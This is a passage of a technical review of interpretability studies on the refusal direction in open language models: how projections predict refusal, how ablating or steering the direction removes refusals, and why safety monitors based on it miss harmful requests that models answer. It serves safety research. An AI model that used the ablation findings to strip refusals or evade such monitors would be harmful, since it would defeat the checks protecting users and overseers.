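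The harmfulness direction accounts for only about a third of the total change, and most of the rest comes from directions that the experiment didn't identify. The change of 0.026 is barely above 0.024, the smallest change that the experiment could reliably detect. The experiment also measured a projection rather than whether OLMo refused. In a related test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so a larger projection may not have changed many replies.

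Reblitz-Richardson also compared refusal with moral judgement, using 16 moral directions and more pairs. Copying these directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral-judgement signal but only 24% of the effect on refusal. The paper gives no confidence interval for that gap, and the interval for a closely related difference includes zero.

Llama did not fit the pattern, since copying the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement, while copying the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Its refusal signal therefore seems to depend on moral content more broadly. In Qwen, the moral directions reproduced 54% and the harmfulness direction 38%, but the result was inconclusive because there were only 19 pairs. The same test wasn't run on GPT-OSS, where ablating any single direction failed to remove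 refusal cleanly.

Reply inversion also gave mixed results. Adding the harmfulness direction changed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in a first test on Llama 3.1 8B. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with random directions of equal size as a control, the harmfulness direction changed no answers and pushed the model towards calling requests safe. The causal support from this task therefore comes from Qwen, and Zhao and colleagues' result for the closely related Llama 3 8B needs the same control.

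Another experiment tested whether a model can lose its refusals and keep its moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in three of the models and gave them 48 moral scenarios to judge:

| Model | Refusal rate, before and after | Moral judgement accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5%, 0% | 75%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100%, 0% | 87.5%, 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90%, 47.5% | 75%, 60.4% |

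OLMo and Qwen stopped refusing, and their accuracy changed no more than it did when random directions were ablated. Llama's refusal rate only halved, but its accuracy fell by almost 15 percentage points. Ablating random directions of equal size left Llama's accuracy at about 75%, so general damage doesn't explain the fall. These results suggest that refusal is easier to separate from moral judgement in some models than in others, though judging a story isn't the same as judging a user's request.

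### What a low projection means

If the two signals are separate, a low projection onto the refusal direction doesn't show that the model judged the request harmless. The model may have represented the request as harmful at an earlier token and still not refuse it. Zhao and colleagues and Chua and colleagues both find that some adversarial prompts lower the refusal signal while the harm signal stays. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests, the harmfulness score at the last instruction token barely changed. A high projection doesn't show that the model judged the request harmful either, since the model may be about to refuse a harmless request.

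*Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, uses the projection onto the refusal direction as a "harmfulness score". This works on ordinary prompts, where the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. But the score could miss harmful requests that the model is inclined to answer, which are the ones a defence most needs to catch. The method averages the score over several extracts from the conversation, which may recover some of the missing signal.

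The last post-instruction token probably also carries some information about harm. After the fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues took the average activation on harmful prompts that the model now answered and subtracted the average on harmless prompts that it answered. Adding this vector still caused many refusals, although the model had refused none of the prompts used to compute it. Siu and colleagues' experiment with models that refused everything suggests the same for Llama. Either harm is still represented at that token, or a tendency to refuse remains there but is too weak to affect the reply.

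It is also hard to show that something is absent at that token. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), a companion paper, Reblitz-Richardson reports that activations there vary mainly along about 9 to 15 directions, far fewer than at the tokens of the request itself. In the paper's check, each of OLMo's moral directions overlapped with the others by 0.40 to 0.47, although all of them represent moral content. Random directions that varied in the same way as the activations reached 0.56. A low overlap at this token therefore can't show that moral content is missing.

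A fall in the projection can be just as hard to interpret. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments for complying into GPT-OSS's reasoning, the projection onto the refusal direction fell, but projections onto about one in five random directions changed by at least as much.

Researchers could instead use the harmfulness direction to measure how a model judged a request, but a low value there is also ambiguous. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score detected only 34% of the unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 32% with Llama 3. In another collection, adding a few dozen examples of the relevant kind of harm to the harmful average raised detection to around 90% in most categories. A low score may therefore mean only that the request differs from those used to compute the average.

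## Does the size of the projection predict which prompts are refused?

Researchers can test whether the projection separates harmful prompts from harmless ones (harm detection) and whether it separates refused prompts from answered ones within a single kind of prompt, such as harmful requests (refusal prediction). Success at harm detection doesn't guarantee success at refusal prediction, because models sometimes represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, as Zhao and colleagues found.

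A projection onto the refusal direction should separate harmful prompts from benign ones well, because the direction comes from contrasting the two. Many reported AUROCs measure only this separation. For example, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares harmful prompts with benign ones.

If a set mixes harmful and harmless prompts, a score that only detects harm can still separate refused prompts from answered ones. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones, and the score is 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one. Pairing each of the 95 refused prompts with each of the 105 answered ones gives 9,975 pairs. The refused prompt has the higher score in 8,550 pairs and the same score in 1,375. Ties count as half, so the AUROC for refusal is (8,550 + 687.5) / 9,975 = 0.93. Within the harmful prompts alone, or the harmless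 ones alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

Matching prompts by topic doesn't separate refusal from harm either. In the matched sets that Son and colleagues built, a probe distinguished unsafe prompts from their answerable versions with 82% to 86% accuracy, but the edit that made each prompt answerable also made it harmless.

### From a ranking to a probability

Suppose three refused prompts have projections of 4.0, 3.0 and 1.5, and three answered prompts have projections of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one refused and one answered prompt in which the refused prompt has the higher projection. There are nine such pairs. The refused prompts at 4.0 and 3.0 are above all three answered prompts, which gives six pairs, and the one at 1.5 is above two of them, which gives two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

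AUROC depends only on the order of the projections, so a cutoff that works on one set of prompts may fail on another with the same AUROC. In the example, a cutoff of 1.0 flags all three refused prompts and one answered prompt. If a new system prompt raised every projection by 3 without changing any reply, the AUROC would still be 0.89. But the answered prompts would then be at 5.0, 3.5 and 2.0, so the same cutoff would flag all six prompts.

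AUROC also doesn't depend on how common refusals are, but the probability that a particular prompt is refused depends heavily on it. If the projections of refused and answered prompts are each normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.93 means that a cutoff halfway between the two averages flags about 85% of refused prompts and about 15% of answered ones. If the model refuses half of the prompts, 85% of the flagged prompts are refused, but if it refuses only 6%, about 27% are.

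To convert projections into probabilities of refusal, researchers have to fit a curve and then check its calibration. If it is well calibrated, the model refuses about 70% of the prompts to which the curve assigns a 70% chance of refusal. The check has to use new prompts, preferably of a new kind, since the curve could be accurate only on prompts like those used to fit it.

A model that samples its replies may also refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) deals with this by generating 25 replies to each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. One of its comparisons keeps only prompts for which at least 80% of the replies clearly refuse or at least 80% clearly comply. This is a reasonable way to get two distinct groups for computing a direction. But testing only on these prompts would make refusals look easier to predict than they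 are, and it couldn't show whether intermediate projections go with intermediate refusal rates.

### Refusals of suicidal-ideation disclosures

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more informative tests of refusal prediction. The prompts are disclosures, posts in which people write about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most express distress and don't ask for anything dangerous, but some models decline to respond to them. The prompts are all of one broad kind, and the model refuses some and engages with others.

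The posts came from three collections: 1,504 from a peer-support forum on Reddit, 1,500 from SH-Detection (social-media posts labelled for self-harm) and 243 from X-Sensitive (posts on X with sensitive content). A judge model, GPT-5-nano, classified each reply. In an explicit refusal, the model says it can't or won't help. A broader category, "any refusal", also includes replies that only refer the person to somebody else or only offer generic sympathy that could follow almost any post.

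Goel and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, taken from the prompts that Arditi and colleagues released. They first removed the five harmful instructions that mentioned suicide or self-harm, so that the direction couldn't just reflect the topic of the posts. They read activations at the last token before the reply and ignored the five coordinates with the largest average values at each layer, because these could dominate the projection.

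On new generic instructions, the projection separated harmful from harmless with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 in all six open models examined. Its AUROC for refusals of disclosures was lower, but usually well above chance. The table gives the results for the two models that refused most often, with the number of refusals in brackets. In each case the comparison is with posts the model engaged with.

| Model and type of refusal | Reddit | SH-Detection | X-Sensitive |
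|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, explicit | 0.90 (139) | 0.85 (213) | 0.73 (47) |
| Phi-4-mini, any | 0.74 (323) | 0.77 (313) | 0.68 (69) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explicit | 0.93 (83) | 0.88 (92) | 0.88 (33) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, any | 0.89 (194) | 0.85 (142) | 0.84 (46) |

The projection therefore predicts refusals of a kind not used to compute the direction. It predicts explicit refusals better than the broader category, especially in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. A vector computed from prompts that models refuse outright might well not capture a tendency to give vague sympathy or a phone number.

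The other four models rarely refused, so there is much less evidence for them. Goel and colleagues report an AUROC only where there were at least 20 refusals. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC was 0.94 for explicit refusals on SH-Detection, based on 23 refusals. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC for any refusal was 0.83 on Reddit and 0.49, or chance, on SH-Detection. The SH-Detection result is based on only 20 refusals, but its sampling error of roughly ±0.13 is too small to explain the gap between 0.49 and the results for Llama. So the projection doesn't predict refusal in every model, at least when researchers measure it halfway through the layers.

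The choice of layer also complicates the Phi-4-mini results, because it may have made the AUROCs somewhat too high. Goel and colleagues present each model's middle layer as a common reference point, but they also say that refusal prediction on the disclosures informed their choice of layer 16, Phi-4-mini's middle layer.

The posts probably also differ in how closely they resemble harmful requests, since one person may describe a plan while another writes about loneliness. If models refuse the posts that look most like harmful requests, a direction that represented harm would also get a good AUROC. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that models interpret disclosures as harmful requests.

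Even an AUROC of 0.93 wouldn't make the projection a reliable predictor of refusal. Llama explicitly refused 83 of the Reddit posts and engaged with about 1,300, so it refused about 6% of these two groups combined. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier, Llama would have refused only about a quarter of the posts above the halfway cutoff.

The replies also changed between runs. For their interventions, Goel and colleagues took every post that a model had refused and an equal number that it had engaged with, so the model had refused half of these posts in the first run. When they generated new replies without any intervention, the models refused between 30% and 40%. Random sampling probably explains part of this difference, and the settings may also have changed. Either way, a label based on one reply is a noisy measure of how likely the model is to refuse. That noise would usually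 lower the AUROC, so the projection may predict the likelihood of refusal better than the table suggests.

### Does removing the direction stop these refusals?

To test whether the models use the direction, Goel and colleagues ablated it in Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They began with 100 generic harmful requests:

| Model | No intervention | Refusal direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
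|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 95% refused | 12% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% refused | 2% | 89% |

Ablation also almost eliminated explicit refusals of disclosures. In Phi-4-mini, they fell from 20–31% of replies, depending on the collection, to at most 0.7%. In Llama, refusals of any type fell from 30–39% to at most 0.7%. Ablating a random direction lowered the rates by at most about 4 percentage points.

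Ablation did not reduce the less explicit refusals in Phi-4-mini. On the Reddit posts, replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy made up 15.6% of replies before ablation and 18.1% after it. This fits the AUROCs, since the projection also predicted these replies poorly in Phi-4-mini. In Llama, where the projection predicted them better, ablation removed them almost completely. The direction seems to cover a wider range of refusals in Llama than in Phi-4-mini.

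The evidence from adding the direction is weaker. Adding half the vector made Phi-4-mini refuse 72% of harmless instructions, but 45% of its replies were degenerate (highly repetitive or mostly not words). The same addition made Llama refuse only 10%.

### Does clinician guidance work through the projection?

The clinicians on the team wrote a protocol for responding to disclosures. Under it, the model should acknowledge the person's distress, check on their immediate safety where needed, and help them reach human support. Adding the protocol to the prompt greatly reduced refusals in the models that had refused most. It also lowered the projection onto the refusal direction by about 2 to 4 standard deviations in Phi-4-mini and 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama, depending on the layer and collection.

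The guidance might reduce refusals by lowering the projection, or it might affect the two separately. To find out, Goel and colleagues measured how much the guidance lowered the projection on average, which they call g. They subtracted g along the refusal direction when the prompt contained no guidance, and added it when the prompt did. If the projection explains the effect, subtracting g should reduce refusals without guidance, and adding g should restore them when guidance is present. The table shows the share of Reddit posts that received any type of refusal, with shifts of equal size along a random direction as the control.

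| Condition | Phi-4-mini, refusal direction | Phi-4-mini, random direction | Llama 3.1 8B, refusal direction | Llama 3.1 8B, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.3% | 35.3% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| No guidance, g subtracted | 15.2% | 32.8% | 14.9% | 31.7% |
| Guidance | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Guidance, g added back | 10.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The results for Phi-4-mini partly support the explanation. Subtracting g achieved 60% of the guidance's reduction, but adding it back undid only about a quarter of that reduction. On the other two collections, adding g back had a larger effect and raised refusals above their level without guidance. On SH-Detection, for example, refusals rose from 18.5% to 47.0%, compared with 37.4% without guidance.

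The random shift used as a control also lowered refusals. On SH-Detection, adding it lowered them from 18.5% to 6.5%, so the size of a disturbance matters in this model as well as its direction. Goel and colleagues also repeated the Reddit experiment at layer 21, which they had chosen using generic instructions alone. Ablation worked at least as well there. Subtracting g lowered refusals to 18.7%, but the random shift lowered them to 24.0%, so only part of the effect came from the refusal direction.

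In Llama, adding g back had no effect, which is good evidence that the guidance's other effects are enough to prevent refusal. Goel and colleagues say that random shifts reduced Llama's refusals about as much as subtracting g did, but their figures support this only for explicit refusals, which fell from 18.6% to 6.2% with the refusal direction and to 7.7% with the random one. For refusals of any type, their table shows a large difference. So the projection probably influences Llama's refusals, even though it doesn't explain why the guidance reduces them.

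### Fewer refusals, but riskier replies

Goel and colleagues also had a judge model check each reply against 29 risks, such as missing signs of danger, giving inaccurate information or affirming a harmful belief. After ablation, the share of replies to Reddit posts with at least one such risk rose from 44.7% to 71.4% in Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% in Llama. The share of risky replies rose in five of the six combinations of model and collection. The models also named the risk of suicide or self-harm less often. Ablating a random direction changed the share of risky replies to the Reddit posts by at most about 3 points, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase.

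With the guidance, under 3% of replies to the same posts contained a flagged risk. When Goel and colleagues restored some of Phi-4-mini's refusals by adding g back, the figure was only 3.7%. So most of the improvement must come from how the guidance changes the replies themselves, not from the drop in refusals. These ratings come from a judge model and don't measure how the replies affect the people who receive them, but they show that a lower projection can't be taken as a sign of a better reply.

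### Harmless requests with emotional wording

If rewording requests without changing what they ask for raises both the projection and the refusal rate, differences in harm are less likely to explain the link between the two. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *EmoRSS* with 512 harmful and harmless requests. They made an emotional version of each by adding a first-person statement of feeling at the start. Human annotators and a judge model checked a sample to confirm that the additions hadn't changed the request's aim or risk.

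Their direction is the weights of a probe, not the refusal direction. At each layer, they trained a probe on the activation just before the reply to tell refused from answered requests in the plain versions, and they kept the probe from the layer with the highest AUROC. The set mixed harmful and harmless requests. In the test half, Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of the plain harmful requests and refused 17% of the harmless ones. For Llama, the label "refused" therefore nearly coincided with "harmful", and the probe could have got a high AUROC mainly by detecting harm.

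Rewording harmless requests in emotional language, without changing what they asked for, raised their average projection onto this direction in both models, along with the models' tendency to open with a refusal word. The refusal rate rose from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3 8B. Harmful requests didn't show the same consistent shift. These averages don't show whether the requests whose projections rose most were the ones the models began to refuse.

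When Miao and colleagues reversed the shift along this single direction, little changed. They made the edit at the last token before the reply and compared it with a random direction:

| Refusal rate on harmless requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| Emotional wording | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Emotional wording, probe direction reversed | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| Emotional wording, random direction | 19.5% | 21.1% |
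| Emotional wording, 32 features reversed | 18.8% | 18.0% |

In Llama, the random direction reduced refusals more than the probe direction did. The last row uses 32 sparse-autoencoder features chosen for their similarity to the probe direction. Reversing the emotional shift in those features reduced refusals slightly more, but in Qwen most of the extra refusals remained. Miao and colleagues conclude that one direction can't capture the effect of emotional wording. They got much larger reductions by multiplying the 32-feature edit by 10 or 20, but an edit that size is far larger than the shift emotion causes, so its effect is weak evidence about how emotion causes refusals.

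The weak result might also be specific to the probe direction, since a direction that separates two groups well can be a poor one to intervene on. For comparison, Miao and colleagues removed a single refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues. This halved the refusal rate on emotional requests in Qwen, to 11.5%, but raised it in Llama to 26.1%, so this direction did not control these refusals consistently either.

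### What the question alone reveals

A high AUROC may also reflect something obvious in the text of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, which covers refusals for lack of knowledge, tests for this by comparing its probe with classifiers given only the question. Of 784 factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. Comparing the wrong answers with the refusals roughly controls for whether the model can answer correctly, since it failed to do so in both cases.

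A probe on the last layer separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944. Its accuracy can be compared with simpler methods:

| Model | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best classifier using only the question | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% |

In Qwen, the words of the question account for more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. All of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and those questions usually mentioned a year. When the comparison included only such questions, the probe still beat the text classifiers by 9.6 percentage points, so the activations contain information that the text classifiers don't capture. In Llama, the probe's margin on these questions was within the noise, but on two other sets of questions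 a probe for refusal beat the text classifiers by 18 to 25 points.

The same baseline would be useful for the disclosures. If a classifier could predict Llama's refusals from the posts alone with an AUROC of 0.90, the projection's 0.93 would be much less informative.

The 0.944 was also measured with a trained probe and doesn't apply to a difference-in-means vector. The difference-in-means vector from wrong answers to refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the probe's direction, and it partly picked up whether a question was about current events. The probe's direction mostly represented the word "As", which Qwen uses to open refusals such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Pushing activations along it made the replies to 97% of the wrongly answered questions begin with a typical refusal opening, but only 30% of the replies were refusals, since the model often went on to answer anyway.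 Forcing the reply to start with "As" produced refusals 37% of the time. So close to the output, a large projection may be a good predictor of the first word but a much poorer predictor of whether the whole reply is a refusal.

### The same harmful request in different wordings

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closest to a test matched for harm. Karne wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Judge models and human annotators checked that the versions of each request had the same aim. Gemma 4 31B answered about half of the indirect versions but only 2% of the blunt ones.

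At each level of bluntness, the requests that the model answered had much lower projections onto the refusal direction than those it refused. All of these requests are harmful, so the gap can't be due just to a difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Projections onto a harmfulness direction showed the same pattern, averaging 1.2 to 1.5 for answered requests and 3.1 to 4.9 for refused ones, in units of the standard deviation among ordinary harmless messages. Karne also tested a monitor based on this harmfulness projection, with a cutoff that flagged 1% of harmless messages. Among the indirect requests, it flagged 66% of those that the model refused but only 24% of those that it answered.

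The gap along the refusal direction is evidence that the projection is related to refusal among harmful requests, but it doesn't rule out a role for harm. Within one level of wording, the refused and answered requests are different requests, and the refused ones may be more harmful. The harmfulness direction showed the same pattern, so the refusal direction might add no further information about which requests are refused. Comparing two versions of the same request keeps the aim constant but changes the wording, and softer wording seems to make the model represent the request as less harmful.

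Karne's labels are also biased toward "answered", because one compliant reply in eight attempts was enough for a prompt to count as answered. A prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being labeled as answered, so the model may usually refuse many of the prompts in the answered group.

### A test that could settle the matter

A better test would use harmful requests that people have rated as equally severe, with similar topics and equally explicit wording. The set would include some requests the model usually refuses and some it usually answers. A separate set of harmless requests would also include both kinds. About 100 refused and 100 answered prompts in each set would be enough to measure an AUROC of 0.8 to within about 0.06.

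The researchers would have to fix the layer and token before looking at these prompts, for instance by using generic instructions to choose them. If they picked the best of many combinations afterwards, the projection would seem to predict refusals better than it does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* similarly notes that picking the best of 29 layers for its own probes would produce a small advantage even if the activations held no signal.

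They would then sample each prompt many times, fit a curve from projection to refusal rate on one collection, and report how far the curve's predictions are from the observed rates on another. They should also report how well the harmfulness direction and a text-only classifier predict refusal on the same prompts. If the projection's AUROC among equally harmful requests stayed near 0.9 and was clearly higher than both of theirs, the refusal direction would predict refusal itself. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the high figures on ordinary prompts came from detecting harm.

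## How the signal builds up from layer to layer

Most measurements of the projection come from one or two layers of a model. Measuring it at every layer could show where the refusal signal forms, but raw projections from different layers aren't comparable.

Activations usually get longer with depth, because every layer adds to the residual stream, and the differences between groups of prompts grow with them. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, the difference vector for the persona that a Llama model adopts grows from a length of 0.1 at the start to 4.9 at layer 20 and 61 at layer 32. So a gap of 5 between two groups of prompts could be very large in an early layer and trivial in the last one. The extra length adds little information by itself. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that, for the concepts it tested,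 probes worked almost as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

Each layer has its own difference-in-means vector. A projection of 4 at layer 10 and a projection of 4 at layer 20 are lengths along different directions, so they don't show that anything stayed the same between those layers.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* corrects for growth by dividing each layer's refusal vector by the average length of the activations there. That gives the gap as a share of a typical activation, but it ignores how much the prompts within each group vary. To see how well a layer separates the groups, researchers can divide by the standard deviation instead:

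separation = (average harmful projection − average harmless projection) / standard deviation within each group

Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful projection | 3 | 30 |
| Average harmless projection | 1 | 10 |
| Raw gap | 2 | 20 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 0.5 | 10 |
| Separation | 4 | 2 |
| AUROC, if projections are normally distributed | 0.998 | 0.92 |

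The raw gap between the group means is ten times larger at layer 30, but the groups overlap more. To measure separation, the gap must be divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The standard deviation over all the prompts increases with the gap, so using it would keep the separation from ever exceeding 2 when the groups are of equal size. Rescaling the projections doesn't affect AUROC, because it doesn't change their order.

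If growth in activation length isn't corrected for, a signal can seem to appear in a later layer than it does. Son and colleagues report that the difference between refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety emerges only in the last few layers. They projected each layer's average shift from answered to refused prompts onto a direction from the final layer, without correcting for length. An early difference could be too small to see on that scale. They found a similar pattern with directions from other layers, but this check doesn't correct for growth either.

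Raw projections onto one fixed direction are still useful for measuring how much each layer adds along it.

### Refusal across 64 layers

In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) measured how well each layer of Qwen3.5-VL-27B predicts refusal. They used 324 prompts, presenting each of 108 harmful messages as a direct statement, as a question, and as the question followed by "Yes." The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions with "Yes" added.

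Xu and colleagues assigned each prompt to whichever of the three forms had the nearest average activation, and got at least 323 of the 324 right at every layer, including layer 1. Refusal became easy to predict much later. At each layer, they computed a difference-in-means vector from answered prompts to refused ones and tested it on held-out prompts. The AUROC for refusal first passed 0.95 at layer 31, about halfway through the model, and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55.

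A layer can separate two kinds of prompts almost perfectly and still be much worse at predicting which ones the model will refuse. Phrasing a message as a question made refusal less likely, but the separation at layer 1 isn't evidence that the model had begun to form a refusal there.

Xu and colleagues also looked for the layers at which the activations affect the reply. They took 13 messages that the model refused as statements but not in either of the other forms. While the model processed the question with "Yes", they replaced the activations at the last two tokens with those from the statement, one layer at a time, and measured how much this reduced the gap between the two forms in the scores for the first output token. Up to layer 24, the replacement closed at most 3% of the gap. It closed 13% at layer 33, 40% at layer 37, 60% at layer 48 and 87% at layer 51, and the percentage then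 hardly changed until layer 60.

So refusal was already fairly predictable around layer 31, even though replacing these activations there still had little effect. One likely reason is that later attention layers could bring in information from the rest of the prompt, which hadn't changed.

At layer 52, the refusal signal affected replies. Xu and colleagues took the difference between the two versions and kept only the part along the statement-to-question direction. Adding this part restored refusals in 11 of the 13 cases, but in only one case when they first removed its component along the refusal direction at the last two tokens.

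The form of the prompts can't explain the high AUROCs, because a score that depended only on form would have an AUROC of about 0.65, given the refusal rates above. Harmfulness might explain more, since the refused messages may have been the most harmful ones. The study covers one model and only about 62 refusals, and its vector compares refused prompts with answered ones instead of harmful with harmless. Layers 50 to 55 are also near or beyond where Arditi and colleagues stopped looking for candidate directions, to avoid ones that merely represent the opening words of a reply.

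Other experiments also find that harm is readable at layers before refusal is settled. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip layers to save computation, reports an AUROC of 0.946 for harmfulness at layer 16, yet skipping a single later layer could turn a refusal into compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, Khindkar and Povarova found that ablating their direction for harmful requests had almost no effect at layer 9 but had an effect at layers 20 and 31. At layer 31, the ablation also changed the wording from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous, so the direction may have had more to do with phrasing by that depth.

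### Measuring what each component contributes

To find out where the signal comes from, researchers project the output of each attention or MLP layer onto the refusal direction. If r is the refusal direction and r_c is the difference between a component's average output on harmful prompts and its average output on harmless ones, the component's share is

share = (r_c · r) / (r · r)

The shares of the embedding and all the earlier components add up to 1, because their outputs add up to the residual stream. Suppose r is (3, 4) and is the sum of (2, 3) from an attention layer, (1.5, 1.5) from an MLP and (−0.5, −0.5) from another MLP. Their dot products with r are 18, 10.5 and −3.5. Dividing by 25, the squared length of r, gives shares of 0.72, 0.42 and −0.14. The last share is negative because that MLP's contribution partly cancels the other two along r.

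This calculation covers only direct contributions, so it misses any effect that a component has on the signal through a perpendicular direction.

Arditi and colleagues applied a similar method to attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, in Qwen 1.8B. They projected each head's output at the last token onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful prompts. These heads mainly attended to the user's instruction, so they seem to carry information about the request to where the reply begins. Because the ranking used only harmful prompts, a head that contributed equally on harmless prompts could also have ranked highly.

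In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) used the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in four models. Attention layers made the largest individual contributions in all four. Individual MLPs contributed less, but over a wider range of layers, and in Qwen3 4B the MLPs at layers 12 and 14 contributed negatively.

They also looked for a small set of components whose outputs they could ablate with nearly the same effect as ablating the whole residual stream at the chosen layer:

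| Model | Attention layers in the set | MLPs in the set | Share of all earlier components | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 8 | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 7 | 28% | 91% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 | 38% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 101% |

Most components in each set are MLPs, even though the largest single contributions come from attention. Many small contributions seem to matter together, since the sets account for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction and components with small shares supply the rest.

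Some components also seem to write along the direction for reasons unrelated to refusal. In Phi-4-mini, ablating the direction from every earlier component lowered the MMLU score by 22 percentage points. Ablating it from only the selected components, and in only about half of the coordinates, lowered the score by 2 points.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) seems to disagree about the importance of attention. The study compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. In every chat model, the MLPs contributed more than attention to refusal on harmful prompts, mostly near the end of the network. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contributions in the chat models and 23% in the base models.

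The difference probably comes from what each group measured. Siu and colleagues measured contributions to a difference-in-means vector taken from partway through the model. Weng and colleagues converted the activations before and after each component into scores for output tokens, and recorded how much each component shifted those scores toward refusal words over compliance words. An early signal that hasn't yet affected the choice of words would barely change those scores. Both results would make sense if attention brought information about harm to the final tokens and later MLPs turned it into a refusal.

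Weng and colleagues found some causal evidence for this sequence. Changing the output of early attention layers shifted the model's final preference between refusal and compliance. Resetting the later MLPs to their normal outputs undid much more of that shift than resetting the later attention layers. Chat training strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs, but it didn't consistently make harm easier to read from either the MLPs or the attention layers.

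### Ablating each layer's own direction

Standard ablation removes one layer's vector from every layer. In July 2026, a forum experiment on Llama 3.1 8B tried giving each layer its own vector. It computed the vectors from 297 harmful prompts that the model had refused and an equal number of harmless ones, at the marker that ends the user's turn. It then compared three kinds of ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench:

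| Ablation | Requests not refused | Average refusal metric |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's vector removed at all 32 layers | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own vector removed at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but with layer 12 left alone | 98% | −0.96 |

The few remaining "refusals" were false positives from phrase matching, so every method checked by hand had removed refusal completely. Leaving out layer 12 made no difference, even though its vector had been the most effective in a preliminary comparison. The forum post concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and no single layer is necessary.

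That conclusion goes too far. The experiment shows that leaving layer 12 alone isn't enough to preserve refusal when every other layer is ablated. To show that layer 12 is unnecessary, researchers would have to ablate only that layer and find that the model still refused. Exempting one layer from the ablation is also a very small change. If the vectors at layers 12 and 13 are similar, the ablation at layer 13 removes whatever remained after layer 12.

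On the refusal metric, layer 12's vector did suppress refusal openings more than the layers' own vectors. The metric averaged −3.67 with layer 12's vector, which corresponds to a probability of about 2% that the reply opens with a refusal token, and −0.98 with the layers' own vectors, which corresponds to about 27%. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in this model are most alike around layer 12, so that layer's vector may remove more of both.

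### Redundancy or one signal carried forward

The forum result has at least two possible explanations. Several layers might each produce a refusal signal that is enough on its own, making the signals redundant. Or a few layers might produce one signal that stays in the residual stream, so the vectors from later layers mostly measure that same signal.

*Angular Steering* (2025) reports high cosine similarity between the refusal vectors from the layers of Qwen2.5 7B where refusal is strong. This is weak evidence that one signal is carried forward, because separate layers could also add to the same direction. Siu and colleagues found more specific evidence in Qwen3 4B and Mistral Small, where one attention layer contributed more to the refusal direction than many later components did, although it came 7 to 10 layers before the point of measurement. Its output seems to have passed through those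 layers with little change.

In the same paper, Siu and colleagues ablated only the components outside their selected set. The success rate on harmful requests was then 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini, but 17.8% in Mistral Small and 34.6% in Qwen3 4B. This is some evidence for redundancy in the last two models, where more than one group of components could affect refusal.

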